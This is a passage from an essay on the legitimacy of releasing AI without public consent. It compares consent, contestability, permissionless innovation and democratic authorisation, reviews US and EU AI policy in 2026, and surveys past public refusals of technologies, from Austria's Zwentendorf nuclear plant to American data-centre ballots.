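In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger compared engineering to an experiment on the public. Engineers work with incomplete knowledge, can't be sure how a product will turn out, and learn much about it only once people use it. The people who live with the product are therefore in much the same position as subjects in medical research, from whom researchers need informed consent.

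Releasing AI resembles an experiment more than building most bridges does. OpenAI defends gradual release partly by arguing that it learns things from deployment that it can't learn from research. A company that releases a product to find out how people will misuse it is running something very like an experiment, but a drug company could not test a pill on the public on those terms.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, objected in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. A patient who refuses an operation stops only her own, but a person who refuses to live with AI voice copying would stop it for everybody. In a large population, someone will almost certainly refuse. If each person has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 people all agree is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000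 people, it is about 1 in 22,000.

The veto is also one-sided, because the grandmother could use it to keep the program off the market, but a woman who has lost her voice to illness could not veto that decision.

Martin and Schinzinger saw part of this problem. They proposed that engineers who can't identify each subject should spread the information widely and seek consent from a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to risk. That is workable, but a representative who says yes on behalf of people who would have said no is authorising the project without their individual consent.

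In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable, even without her agreement, if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. By this test, a driver doesn't need every pedestrian's permission, because most pedestrians benefit from a system that includes cars, ambulances and delivery vans. But the test doesn't specify who should judge whether the system is fair.

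The veto objection is much weaker when a company can leave out the people who refuse. The voice company could require proof that a speaker agreed before copying their voice, which would give each speaker a veto over only their own voice. This requirement would not protect the grandmother, who is at risk because of what she hears.

### Who decides, how, and for what

Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation is the most promising basis for the legitimacy of many automated decision systems, and much of *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* explains why the alternatives fall short. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask who exercises power, how, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns the first question, which is why a magistrate may set your bail but a passer-by may not, even if the passer-by would set fairer terms.

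Stone and Mittelstadt criticise writers who study public belief, an approach that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. They also criticise those who look for legitimacy in fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise, which mostly concern how someone uses power. For instance, Calo and Citron argue that automation undermines government agencies because officials no longer understand their own systems well enough to claim expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt think this loss matters, but they deny that restoring the expertise would by itself entitle anyone to the power.

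One of the works Stone and Mittelstadt criticise, the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, shows how easily entitlement and belief can be confused. In it, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan first describe legitimacy as a matter of "whether it is fair to deploy such a system at all". They soon add that institutions need legitimacy to function, because people have to believe that an institution broadly matches social values. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that it is often unclear whether such writers have confused belief with entitlement or are more interested in belief, which is a reasonable thing to study.

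They also distinguish whether an act was legitimate from whether it was justified all things considered. Apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still right for someone to enforce its law against murder. Similarly, a company might do a lot of good with an AI system that it had no right to impose on people. That good could be reason enough to leave the system running, but the complaint about who made the decision would remain.

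### Why theories of the state fit badly

Political philosophers have mostly asked what makes a state legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt apply three of these theories to automated systems, starting with consent. Even a good explanation of the software would not be enough to make people's consent informed. They might also need to know what data it was trained on, how an organisation uses its output and how that is likely to affect them.

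Many people also have no reasonable alternative, for one of three reasons:

- There is only one provider, as when a court runs a risk score on a defendant.
- Every provider in the sector uses such a system.
- An alternative exists but is out of reach, like a school without algorithmic admissions on the far side of the city.

Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimise low-stakes systems, which people can reasonably do without, but not the most important ones.

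The second theory, public reason, comes from John Rawls. He held that power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and when they can justify those essentials using ideas that citizens share, such as equal political rights. Reuben Binns has suggested using such shared reasons to settle disputes over algorithms.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls designed the theory for fundamentals, while the hard choices about algorithms concern details. For example, a court might use a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If it detains everyone with at least a moderate risk score, it will lock up more people who would not have reoffended. If it detains only those with very high scores, it will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Two citizens can agree on every article of the constitution and still choose different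 cut-offs. Shared reasons may be enough when a system has become part of society's basic structure, or when it affects a group with similar views, such as a single profession.

Democratic authorisation does better because it doesn't need agreement on the answer. People who disagree about the cut-off can still have equal influence over who sets it and within what limits. Stone and Mittelstadt defend this against three objections:

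- *Millions of people can't vote on every system.* They don't need to, if they choose their representatives, know what policies they are voting for and can contest the decisions that follow. This part of the argument comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny.
- *The public lacks the expertise.* Legislatures already authorise insurers by setting capital requirements and banning discrimination, without fixing anyone's premium. They could set limits for AI in the same way and leave the technical choices to experts.
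- *Rich people have more influence.* Legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic procedure still gives a system some.

The last reply is the weakest, because Stone and Mittelstadt don't say how much legitimacy is enough. The expensive campaign against the state legislator Alex Bores, which OpenAI's president helped to fund, suggests the shortfall in equality is not small.

Another critic, Johannes Himmelreich, doubts that AI raises a new problem of legitimacy, because it mostly serves institutions that already have coercive power. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for American courts, changed both who held power and the power itself. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on scores that were hard to scrutinise.

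That argument is convincing for courts, but less so for a company that sells a chatbot to willing customers. Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. By that definition, a supermarket exercises power over a corner shop when it opens next door, and few people think it needs a vote first. Stone and Mittelstadt would probably reply that existing law already authorises the supermarket, but an AI company can make the same claim.

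A legislature can authorise a deployment on behalf of its own citizens, but the deployment may also affect people abroad who have no vote in that legislature's elections. For example, a chatbot launched in California may change the job of a translator in Nairobi.

People do seem to want governments involved, but only mildly, and safety seems to matter more to them than who provides it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Proposals that put safety before innovation were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Giving authority to governments rather than companies had only about a quarter of that effect. The preference for government appeared in China, Germany, the UK and the US, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred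 companies.

### Objecting afterwards

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. He argues that people's ability to effectively contest decisions, rather than their consent, keeps power from being arbitrary. He thinks explicit consent from everybody is too much to ask of a government, and tacit consent is so easy to find that it protects nobody. To contest a decision, people need to know the reasons for it, have a channel for objecting, and get a hearing from a body that can change it.

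Pettit was writing about governments, but his idea of contestability applies well to AI. It protects minorities better than a vote does, since a majority of young people could vote to authorise the voice program over the objections of the elderly people it endangers. Under contestability, the grandmother can bring her case however outnumbered she is, and she can object to what the program actually did rather than having to predict it.

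But contesting a decision takes knowledge and effort, and sometimes comes too late. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't appeal. The grandmother may win her case and never recover her savings. The people who were harmed also have to do the work of objecting, while the company carries on.

Stone and Mittelstadt list avenues for contesting decisions under *how* power is used, so on their scheme a company could handle every complaint perfectly and still not be entitled to make the decisions people complained about. A follower of Pettit could reply that once people can reliably overturn a company's decisions, little unaccountable power is left to object to. That seems right if the check really works, but in *On the People's Terms* (2012) Pettit treats contestation as one part of popular control over government, alongside the vote, not as a substitute for elections.

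### Permission as the exception

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to try out new technologies, unless someone makes a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they come up.

His best argument is that the harm from blocking a product can go unnoticed. If someone uses the voice program to defraud a grandmother, she can tell a newspaper. If a regulator blocks it, the woman who could have spoken to her children in her own voice may never learn that it was possible. A regulator who hears only from victims of released products will be too cautious. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan similarly calls for a "try-first" culture of experimentation, which technology optimists praised, according to an analysis on the legal site Just Security.

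A second argument is that whoever grants permission can abuse it. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it alone will control the companies' access to revenue and can demand concessions in return. Some early demands may be reasonable, but later ones could include limits on what a model may say. The objection also applies to democratic authorisation, since an elected government can misuse its licensing power too.

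Relying on the courts after harm occurs works best when victims can identify who harmed them, that person can pay, and money can repair the damage. Lawsuits over the voice program can fail on all three counts, because the caller may be abroad and untraceable, and the company may say it only sold a tool. Other losses, such as a voice actor's loss of work, involve no illegal act. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Thierer's exception for serious harm is meant to cover dangers of that kind, so the disagreement over the most dangerous systems is more about how much evidence of danger should trigger a requirement for permission than about whether permission is ever needed.

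Thierer's supporters and those who demand democratic authorisation also interpret a legislature's inaction differently. Suppose Congress debates a law on voice copying and passes nothing. Those who demand authorisation will say that a voice-copying program has none. Thierer's supporters can say that Congress made a decision by leaving the ordinary law of fraud and negligence in place. They have a point if the legislature considered the matter and chose to leave it alone, but not if the product arrived before most members had heard of it.

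### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel accepts Martin and Schinzinger's premise that a new technology is a social experiment, but in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) he replaces their remedy, individual consent, with sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment. His position is closest to democratic authorisation, because one condition is that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment.

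Many of the other conditions concern contestability. They require that subjects can influence how the experiment is set up, run and stopped, and that organisers are able and willing to adapt or end it. Organisers must also avoid locking society into the technology, and must reverse any harm or compensate for it. Two more conditions preserve part of individual consent by requiring organisers to inform subjects and let them withdraw, though nobody can veto the whole project.

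OpenAI meets some of these conditions. It scales up its releases gradually and monitors what happens, as van de Poel recommends, but no democratic body approved the experiment. The right to withdraw is harder for anyone to honour, because even though users can close their accounts, the grandmother can't opt out of living in a world where voices are easy to fake.

### Too early to know, too late to change

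David Collingridge described a problem for all these views in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change or stop it fairly cheaply, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive because so much else depends on it. One of his examples is the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, and did not foresee the suburbs, traffic jams or smog.

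Part of the Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used, so prior consent is less informed than it looks. Someone who agreed to cars in their first years would have known about the dust but not the later effects. The misuse of OpenAI's early models similarly surprised its staff. A legislature would have had the same difficulty predicting effects, so democratic authorisation doesn't avoid the problem.

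Later correction has the opposite problem, because people have the evidence they lacked at the start but the change is harder to reverse. Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, and customers discover after three years that it handles disputed payments badly. By then the staff have left, the call centre has been converted into flats, and every rival bank has done the same. A regulator could still uphold the complaint, but fixing the problem would cost far more than rejecting the chatbot at the start would have.

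How hard AI is to reverse depends on the kind of system. Within hours, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Even when a system is easy to switch off, the people and businesses that rely on it may not be able to manage without it. Some fear that mistakes with superintelligence would be impossible to correct, which helps explain why the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for public support first.

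Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. This suggests a more modest role for prior permission. A legislature can't know in advance whether the bank's chatbot will turn out well, but it can ask whether the bank would be able to go back to working without it. Stockholm's trial of congestion charging came close to this ideal, because voters had seen the evidence while the charge was still easy to reject.

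### The American review of new models

As of late 2026, no general US law requires permission to release an AI model, but the country's most advanced developers have been waiting for the government's approval.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to design a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The head of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Because the test measures hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but put a million people out of work would not qualify for review.

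Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic ended up withdrawing both models from everyone, and they did not return until 1 July.

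On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got clearance for a broad launch around 8 July. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion earlier, in June. This seems right, at least for the handful of companies at the frontier. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

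So a form of prior permission exists, but it is doubtful whether it counts as democratic authorisation. A second Just Security analysis says that the president could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without an existing statute to rely on or a new law from Congress. The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, reported in October that it was still secret, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

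The public's only role was electing the president. Under Kolodny's conditions, voters should also know what policies they are choosing and be able to contest the results. Trump had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's AI order, so his voters, if anything, chose less oversight. People also can't contest rules they aren't allowed to read. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is hacking, but a writer for Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed.

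None of this shows that restricting Anthropic's models was a mistake. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would preserve the government's ability to restrict models and give it a democratic basis.

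### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The accord asks for four levels of checks on the companies, including outside assessment and scrutiny by an independent board, and refers vaguely to future laws.

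In early December the administration and the companies agreed on dates for some of this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a description of the agreement as nonbinding.

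In Lazar's terms, the accord is about how companies use their power. Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation, and it assumes that the companies should decide what to release. The public appears mainly as an audience. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Good audits might well earn that confidence, and they could make AI safer, but such confidence is perceived legitimacy rather than permission. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Americans were among those who preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

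### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone furthest towards democratic authorisation. The directly elected European Parliament passed the AI Act, a binding law, by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states' governments then approved it. The Act sets rules for high-risk systems and requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (Aletihad, 2026).

Those rules arrive in stages:

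- *August 2024.* The Act entered into force.
- *February 2025.* Bans began to apply to a few practices, such as social scoring.
- *August 2025.* Duties began for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.
- *December 2027.* Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. These were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them.
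- *August 2028.* Rules begin for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys.

Even when the Act is fully in force, officials will seldom have to approve a system before its release. Developers of most high-risk systems will check their own compliance before putting them on the market, as manufacturers of many other products do. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to notify the Commission, test for serious risks and report incidents, but they don't have to wait for approval. The Act resembles Stone and Mittelstadt's insurance example, in which elected bodies set the limits and companies decide within them. It also provides some contestability, because people can complain to a national authority and, for certain high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation.

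The Act requires individual consent in one place. A company testing a high-risk system on people in real conditions, before putting it on the market, must normally obtain their informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. Once the system is on sale, an employer who uses it to sort job applications will have to tell the applicants but won't need their consent. There are practical reasons for the difference, since a trial can leave out anyone who refuses, while a large employer would struggle to run two hiring systems side by side. But Martin and Schinzinger would find it odd to stop requiring consent at launch, because the company goes on learning about its system afterward, from far more people.

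## How have publics refused a technology?

Publics have refused technologies through referendums, city ordinances, street protests and blocked votes among governments, sometimes before anyone had used them and sometimes after years of use. These refusals matter for judging acceptance because putting up with a technology is better evidence of what people want if they could have stopped it.

### Austria's unopened nuclear plant

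By 1978 Austria had finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, and its owners were ready to start it. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted it running, but opposition was growing, even within his Social Democratic party. Parliament passed a law permitting the start and then put that law to a national referendum, the country's first since the Second World War. The law could take effect only if voters approved it.

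On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected nuclear power. The margin was under 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, on a turnout of 64%. Chancellor Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably persuaded some conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power to vote no, and they may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and increased his majority in the general election six months later. Stockholm's voters later did the reverse, keeping a policy but voting out the party behind it.

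Within weeks, parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a further referendum approved one. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, hoping the decision would be reversed. The project cost them about 14 billion schillings (roughly €1 billion), and Austria built a coal-fired power station nearby. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster ended any serious talk of opening Zwentendorf, and in 1999 parliament made the ban part of constitutional law.

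Austrians were almost evenly split over nuclear power but later came to agree on refusing it. People seem to get used to living without a technology, just as they get used to living with one. Chernobyl probably influenced Austrian opinion more than habit did, but anyone who discounts Stockholm's later approval as status quo bias should also discount some of Austria's later opposition.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

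Europeans bought genetically modified (GM) food before they refused it. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well. By 1999 the public had turned against GM food, and the shops withdrew the purée. The early sales did not show lasting public consent.

European governments made the refusal official in June 1999, when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of GM crops until the European Union (EU) had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. The five had enough votes under EU rules to do so. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. People call this pause the de facto moratorium because no law banned the crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006,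 after approvals had resumed, that the delays had broken trade rules.

Farmers in the EU plant very little genetically modified (GM) seed. They grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. A 2015 law let each EU country ban GM crops from its own fields without showing that they were unsafe, and 17 countries did so, as did several regions in other countries. This refusal has hardly affected animal feed. The EU imports millions of tonnes of soya a year for its livestock, and most of it is GM.

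On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters in a Swiss referendum backed a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially, with a majority in every canton and a turnout of about 42%. The government and parliament had recommended rejecting it, but the result was binding. Parliament has since extended the ban several times through ordinary legislative decisions, so the 2005 voters authorised only the first five years.

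### Data centres on American ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Bonatesta's count for the election website Ballotpedia, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), found that the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 measures. Lundry's broader count, *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), found that the same side won 46 of 47, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

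These towns were not a fair sample of the country, because most of the measures came from citizens' petitions, which people organise where they are already angry. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, listed 38 measures by September, 31 of them from petitions. But opposition is widespread. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

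Bonatesta's list marks nine of the 40 results as non-binding. The other 31 were of three kinds:

- *Bans and pauses.* Voters passed five full bans, twelve partial ones (some aimed only at large sites) and three six-month moratoriums.
- *Conditions.* Two measures applied zoning rules to areas that had none, two required a public vote on certain large projects, and one required financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks.
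- *Refused permissions.* Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, threw out four rezonings. Boulder City, Nevada, declined to add data centres to the permitted uses of a piece of land, and Ashville, Ohio, rejected the terms of a planned project.

Some binding votes had less effect than they appeared to. Wilmington's council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, but Lundry writes that the developer's deal reportedly failed over the summer. About 80% of voters then chose to overturn the rezonings, which the developer may no longer have needed.

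The advisory votes were just as lopsided. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said the city council should not approve data centres built to power AI, according to local reports collected in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). The council can ignore the result. The data centre planned there faces a bigger threat from a court case in which its developers are refusing to pay the electricity company $587 million in advance. The payment is meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills.

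Advisory votes can still have an effect if officials are already listening. In Bloomington, Illinois, 77.5% of voters supported a moratorium on the largest data centres. The city council had passed a six-month pause in May and has since drafted rules for developers. Officials who don't listen may lose their jobs, as in Piqua, Ohio, where residents voted to recall the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta.

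The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a new review process for large industrial projects that would have included an independent assessment and at least one public hearing. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, points out that the process would not have affected the data centre Applied Digital is already building there, and that it also covered other kinds of business. The mayor, who opposed the measure as too expensive for a small town, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centres.

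The measure's supporters blame the campaign against them. In Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), one supporter complains that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome. He says he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary. Supporters had wanted the new process because the council approved the Applied Digital project in September 2025, the month after it became public. The Harwood vote did not approve that project, because nobody asked voters about it.

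Four weeks later, on 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Perhaps people are more willing to approve a project once construction has begun, as status quo bias would predict. But this was one town, and the vote was on financing, not on whether to build (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The deal also included payments to make up for lost taxes, so some voters may simply have thought it was a good deal.

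### Bills, land or AI?

Most of the evidence suggests that voters in November were thinking about their electricity bills and their surroundings rather than passing judgement on AI. Lundry calls the vote an affordability election and describes data centres as the part of the affordability issue that voters could see. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres, at 23%. Harm from AI and strain on the electricity grid followed at 15% each, and water use was at 13%. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the public's objection to be about bills, because they are easier to fix than AI.

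Other surveys did at least find the same order of concerns. Fortune's *data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) describes a poll of 6,872 registered voters in which 67% cited rising energy bills. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) quotes an organiser in northern Florida who said that people on their doorsteps brought up utility bills almost every time.

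Changes in opinion over time are better evidence of people's motives than the reasons they give. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose sharply during 2026, while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable. If dislike of AI had driven the rise, that dislike should have grown too.

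Opposition to data centres also rises the closer they are to home. Lundry cites a poll in which New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. People who object to AI itself have little reason to oppose a nearby data centre more than a distant one, so the increase probably reflects local concerns.

Unease about AI seems to be part of why people oppose data centres. In the poll that Fortune described, 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies. *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that 35% supported a new power plant or other electrical infrastructure, more than supported a data centre, and that 49% would rather leave nearby land empty than use it for a data centre. Power plants are also noisy and take up land, so the gap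 needs another explanation, and the pollsters suggest unease about AI. But a power plant also supplies electricity that the neighbours can use, which may explain some of the gap.

Voters also complained about who decides. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. That complaint is close to a demand for authorisation, but it concerns local construction. Hardly any of these ballots were about whether companies should deploy AI, and a voter in Wilmington could reject all four rezonings and still use a chatbot without contradicting herself.

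### Paris's rental scooters

Rental electric scooters arrived in Paris in 2018. Riders found them with an app and left them almost anywhere, often on the pavement. The city cut the number of companies to three and limited the scooters' speed and parking, but complaints continued, partly because of accidents. On 2 April 2023 the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, held a vote asking residents whether to keep them.

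About 103,000 people voted, or 7.5% of those registered, and 89% of them voted against the scooters, so fewer than 7% of registered voters cast a vote against them. The city held the vote in person on a single day. The scooter companies, whose customers were mostly young, had wanted online voting, and they offered customers free rides to the polls.

The vote had no legal force, but Hidalgo had promised to respect it. Doing so was easy because the companies' contracts with the city expired at the end of August, and the city did not renew them. The companies removed their 15,000 scooters and sent many of them to other cities. Parisians can still ride their own scooters, and the same companies continued to rent out bicycles.

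People used the scooters heavily for five years, but that did not mean the public approved. A count of rides would have covered only those who chose to ride, and left out people who never rode but had to walk around the scooters.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed England's schools and the government cancelled the summer exams. Teachers estimated what grade each pupil would have got in A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Because teachers tend to be generous, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the estimates. It worked roughly like this:

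1. Take the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in a subject in recent years.
2. Adjust them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently got the top grade was unlikely to get it. For very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates. This benefited private schools, which have more small classes.

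Ofqual had consulted the public in the spring and found broad support for its plans. When pupils got their results on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than their teachers' estimates. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party complained. Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, England's government let pupils have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

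Support for the grading algorithm turned into rejection once it was used, the opposite of what happened in Stockholm. The people who answered the consultation could not have known whose grades would fall, and nobody voted on the algorithm. The refusal was binding because ministers could overrule the algorithm and chose to do so.

### Facial recognition in San Francisco

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, passed the binding ordinance by eight votes to one. It did not apply to private companies, individuals or federal officers at the airport. The police had tested the technology but said they were not using it, so they gave up little under the ban.

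The ban accidentally outlawed city employees' phones that unlocked with facial recognition, and the board amended it within months to let staff keep them. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had asked other forces several times to run facial recognition searches for them. In March of that year, voters passed Proposition E with about 54% of the vote. It lets the police try out new surveillance tools for up to a year before the board has approved a policy for them. Opponents warned that it could allow facial recognition again.

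Elected politicians had refused the technology in 2019, and five years later voters loosened their rules. Some of those voters may have changed their minds about surveillance. Others were probably worried about crime, which was the measure's main selling point. A refusal can go out of date just as approval can, and people in the same city also changed their minds about robotaxis.

### The refusals compared

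| Refusal | Before or after use | Channel | Binding? | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria, 1978 | Before | National referendum | Yes | 50.5% against | The plant never opened, and the ban is now constitutional law |
| GM crops, EU, 1998–2004 | Mostly before | Governments blocking approvals | In effect | No new approvals for over five years | Most EU countries now ban planting, but GM feed comes in |
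| GM crops, Switzerland, 2005 | Before | National referendum | Yes | 55.7% for a five-year ban | Parliament has extended it several times |
| Data centres, ten US states, 2026 | Mostly before | Local ballots | 31 yes, 9 no | Limits won 40 of 41 | Too early to tell |
| Rental scooters, Paris, 2023 | After five years | City vote | No, but the mayor promised to comply | 89% against, turnout 7.5% | The scooters were gone within five months |
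| Exam algorithm, England, 2020 | After four days | Protest and political pressure | Yes, once ministers decided | About 39% of grades lowered | Pupils got their teachers' grades if higher |
| Facial recognition, San Francisco, 2019 | After tests | City ordinance | Yes | 8 votes to 1 | Voters loosened surveillance rules in 2024 |

### The case against these votes

The most obvious complaint is low turnout. Fewer than 7% of the electorate could remove a service that many people use, so the result may reflect who turned up. But the Parisians who stayed at home had some responsibility for that. They knew there was a vote, when it would end and how to take part, so they came closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for consenting by silence than most users of AI do. It is reasonable to say that they left the decision to others, though their silence did not mean that they opposed scooters.

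A more serious objection is that a local vote can block a project whose benefits go mostly to people elsewhere. Suppose a data centre would be worth $10 a year to each of a million customers, and would cost each of a town's 20,000 residents $100 a year in noise and higher bills. The customers would gain $10 million a year and the residents would lose $2 million, so the country would be better off overall. But the residents would have good reason to vote no, and if every suitable town did the same, nobody would get the benefit.

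This is a reason to compensate the town, not necessarily to take away its vote. If the customers paid each resident $150 a year through slightly higher prices, both groups would be better off. The power to refuse gives residents a chance of getting such a payment. Bargaining works less well when residents object to losing something money can't replace, or when one town demands much more than it would need to make up for the harm.

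Later evidence has also weakened the case for some refusals. The Swiss government funded a research programme on GM plants during the ban. Its 2012 report found no harm to health or the environment from the plants themselves, but parliament extended the ban anyway. In 2016, a large review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that food from GM crops was riskier to eat than other food. People who voted against GM crops because they thought the crops were poisonous were almost certainly wrong.

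Others disliked the power of seed companies or wanted Swiss farming to stay as it was, and safety studies don't address those reasons. The original vote is easier to justify than the extensions. In 2005 voters were asking for time to learn about a technology they saw little need for. By 2012 much of that learning had taken place, so the argument for waiting was weaker.

Zwentendorf is harder to judge. Chernobyl made Austria's refusal look wise to most Austrians, but the Soviet reactor had a very different design and no proper containment building. The coal that Austria burned instead polluted the air and warmed the climate, and over its lifetime a coal plant usually does far more damage to health than a nuclear one. Voters in 1978 could hardly have been expected to consider climate change. In England, refusing the algorithm did not make the grades accurate either. The share of A-levels awarded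 one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% in 2020, and universities had to find places for pupils they had already turned away.

These objections, such as low turnout and mistaken beliefs, would apply equally to a vote to permit a technology. But a country that refuses a technology has to learn what it does from neighbours that permit it, rather than from its own experience.

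### What made refusal possible?

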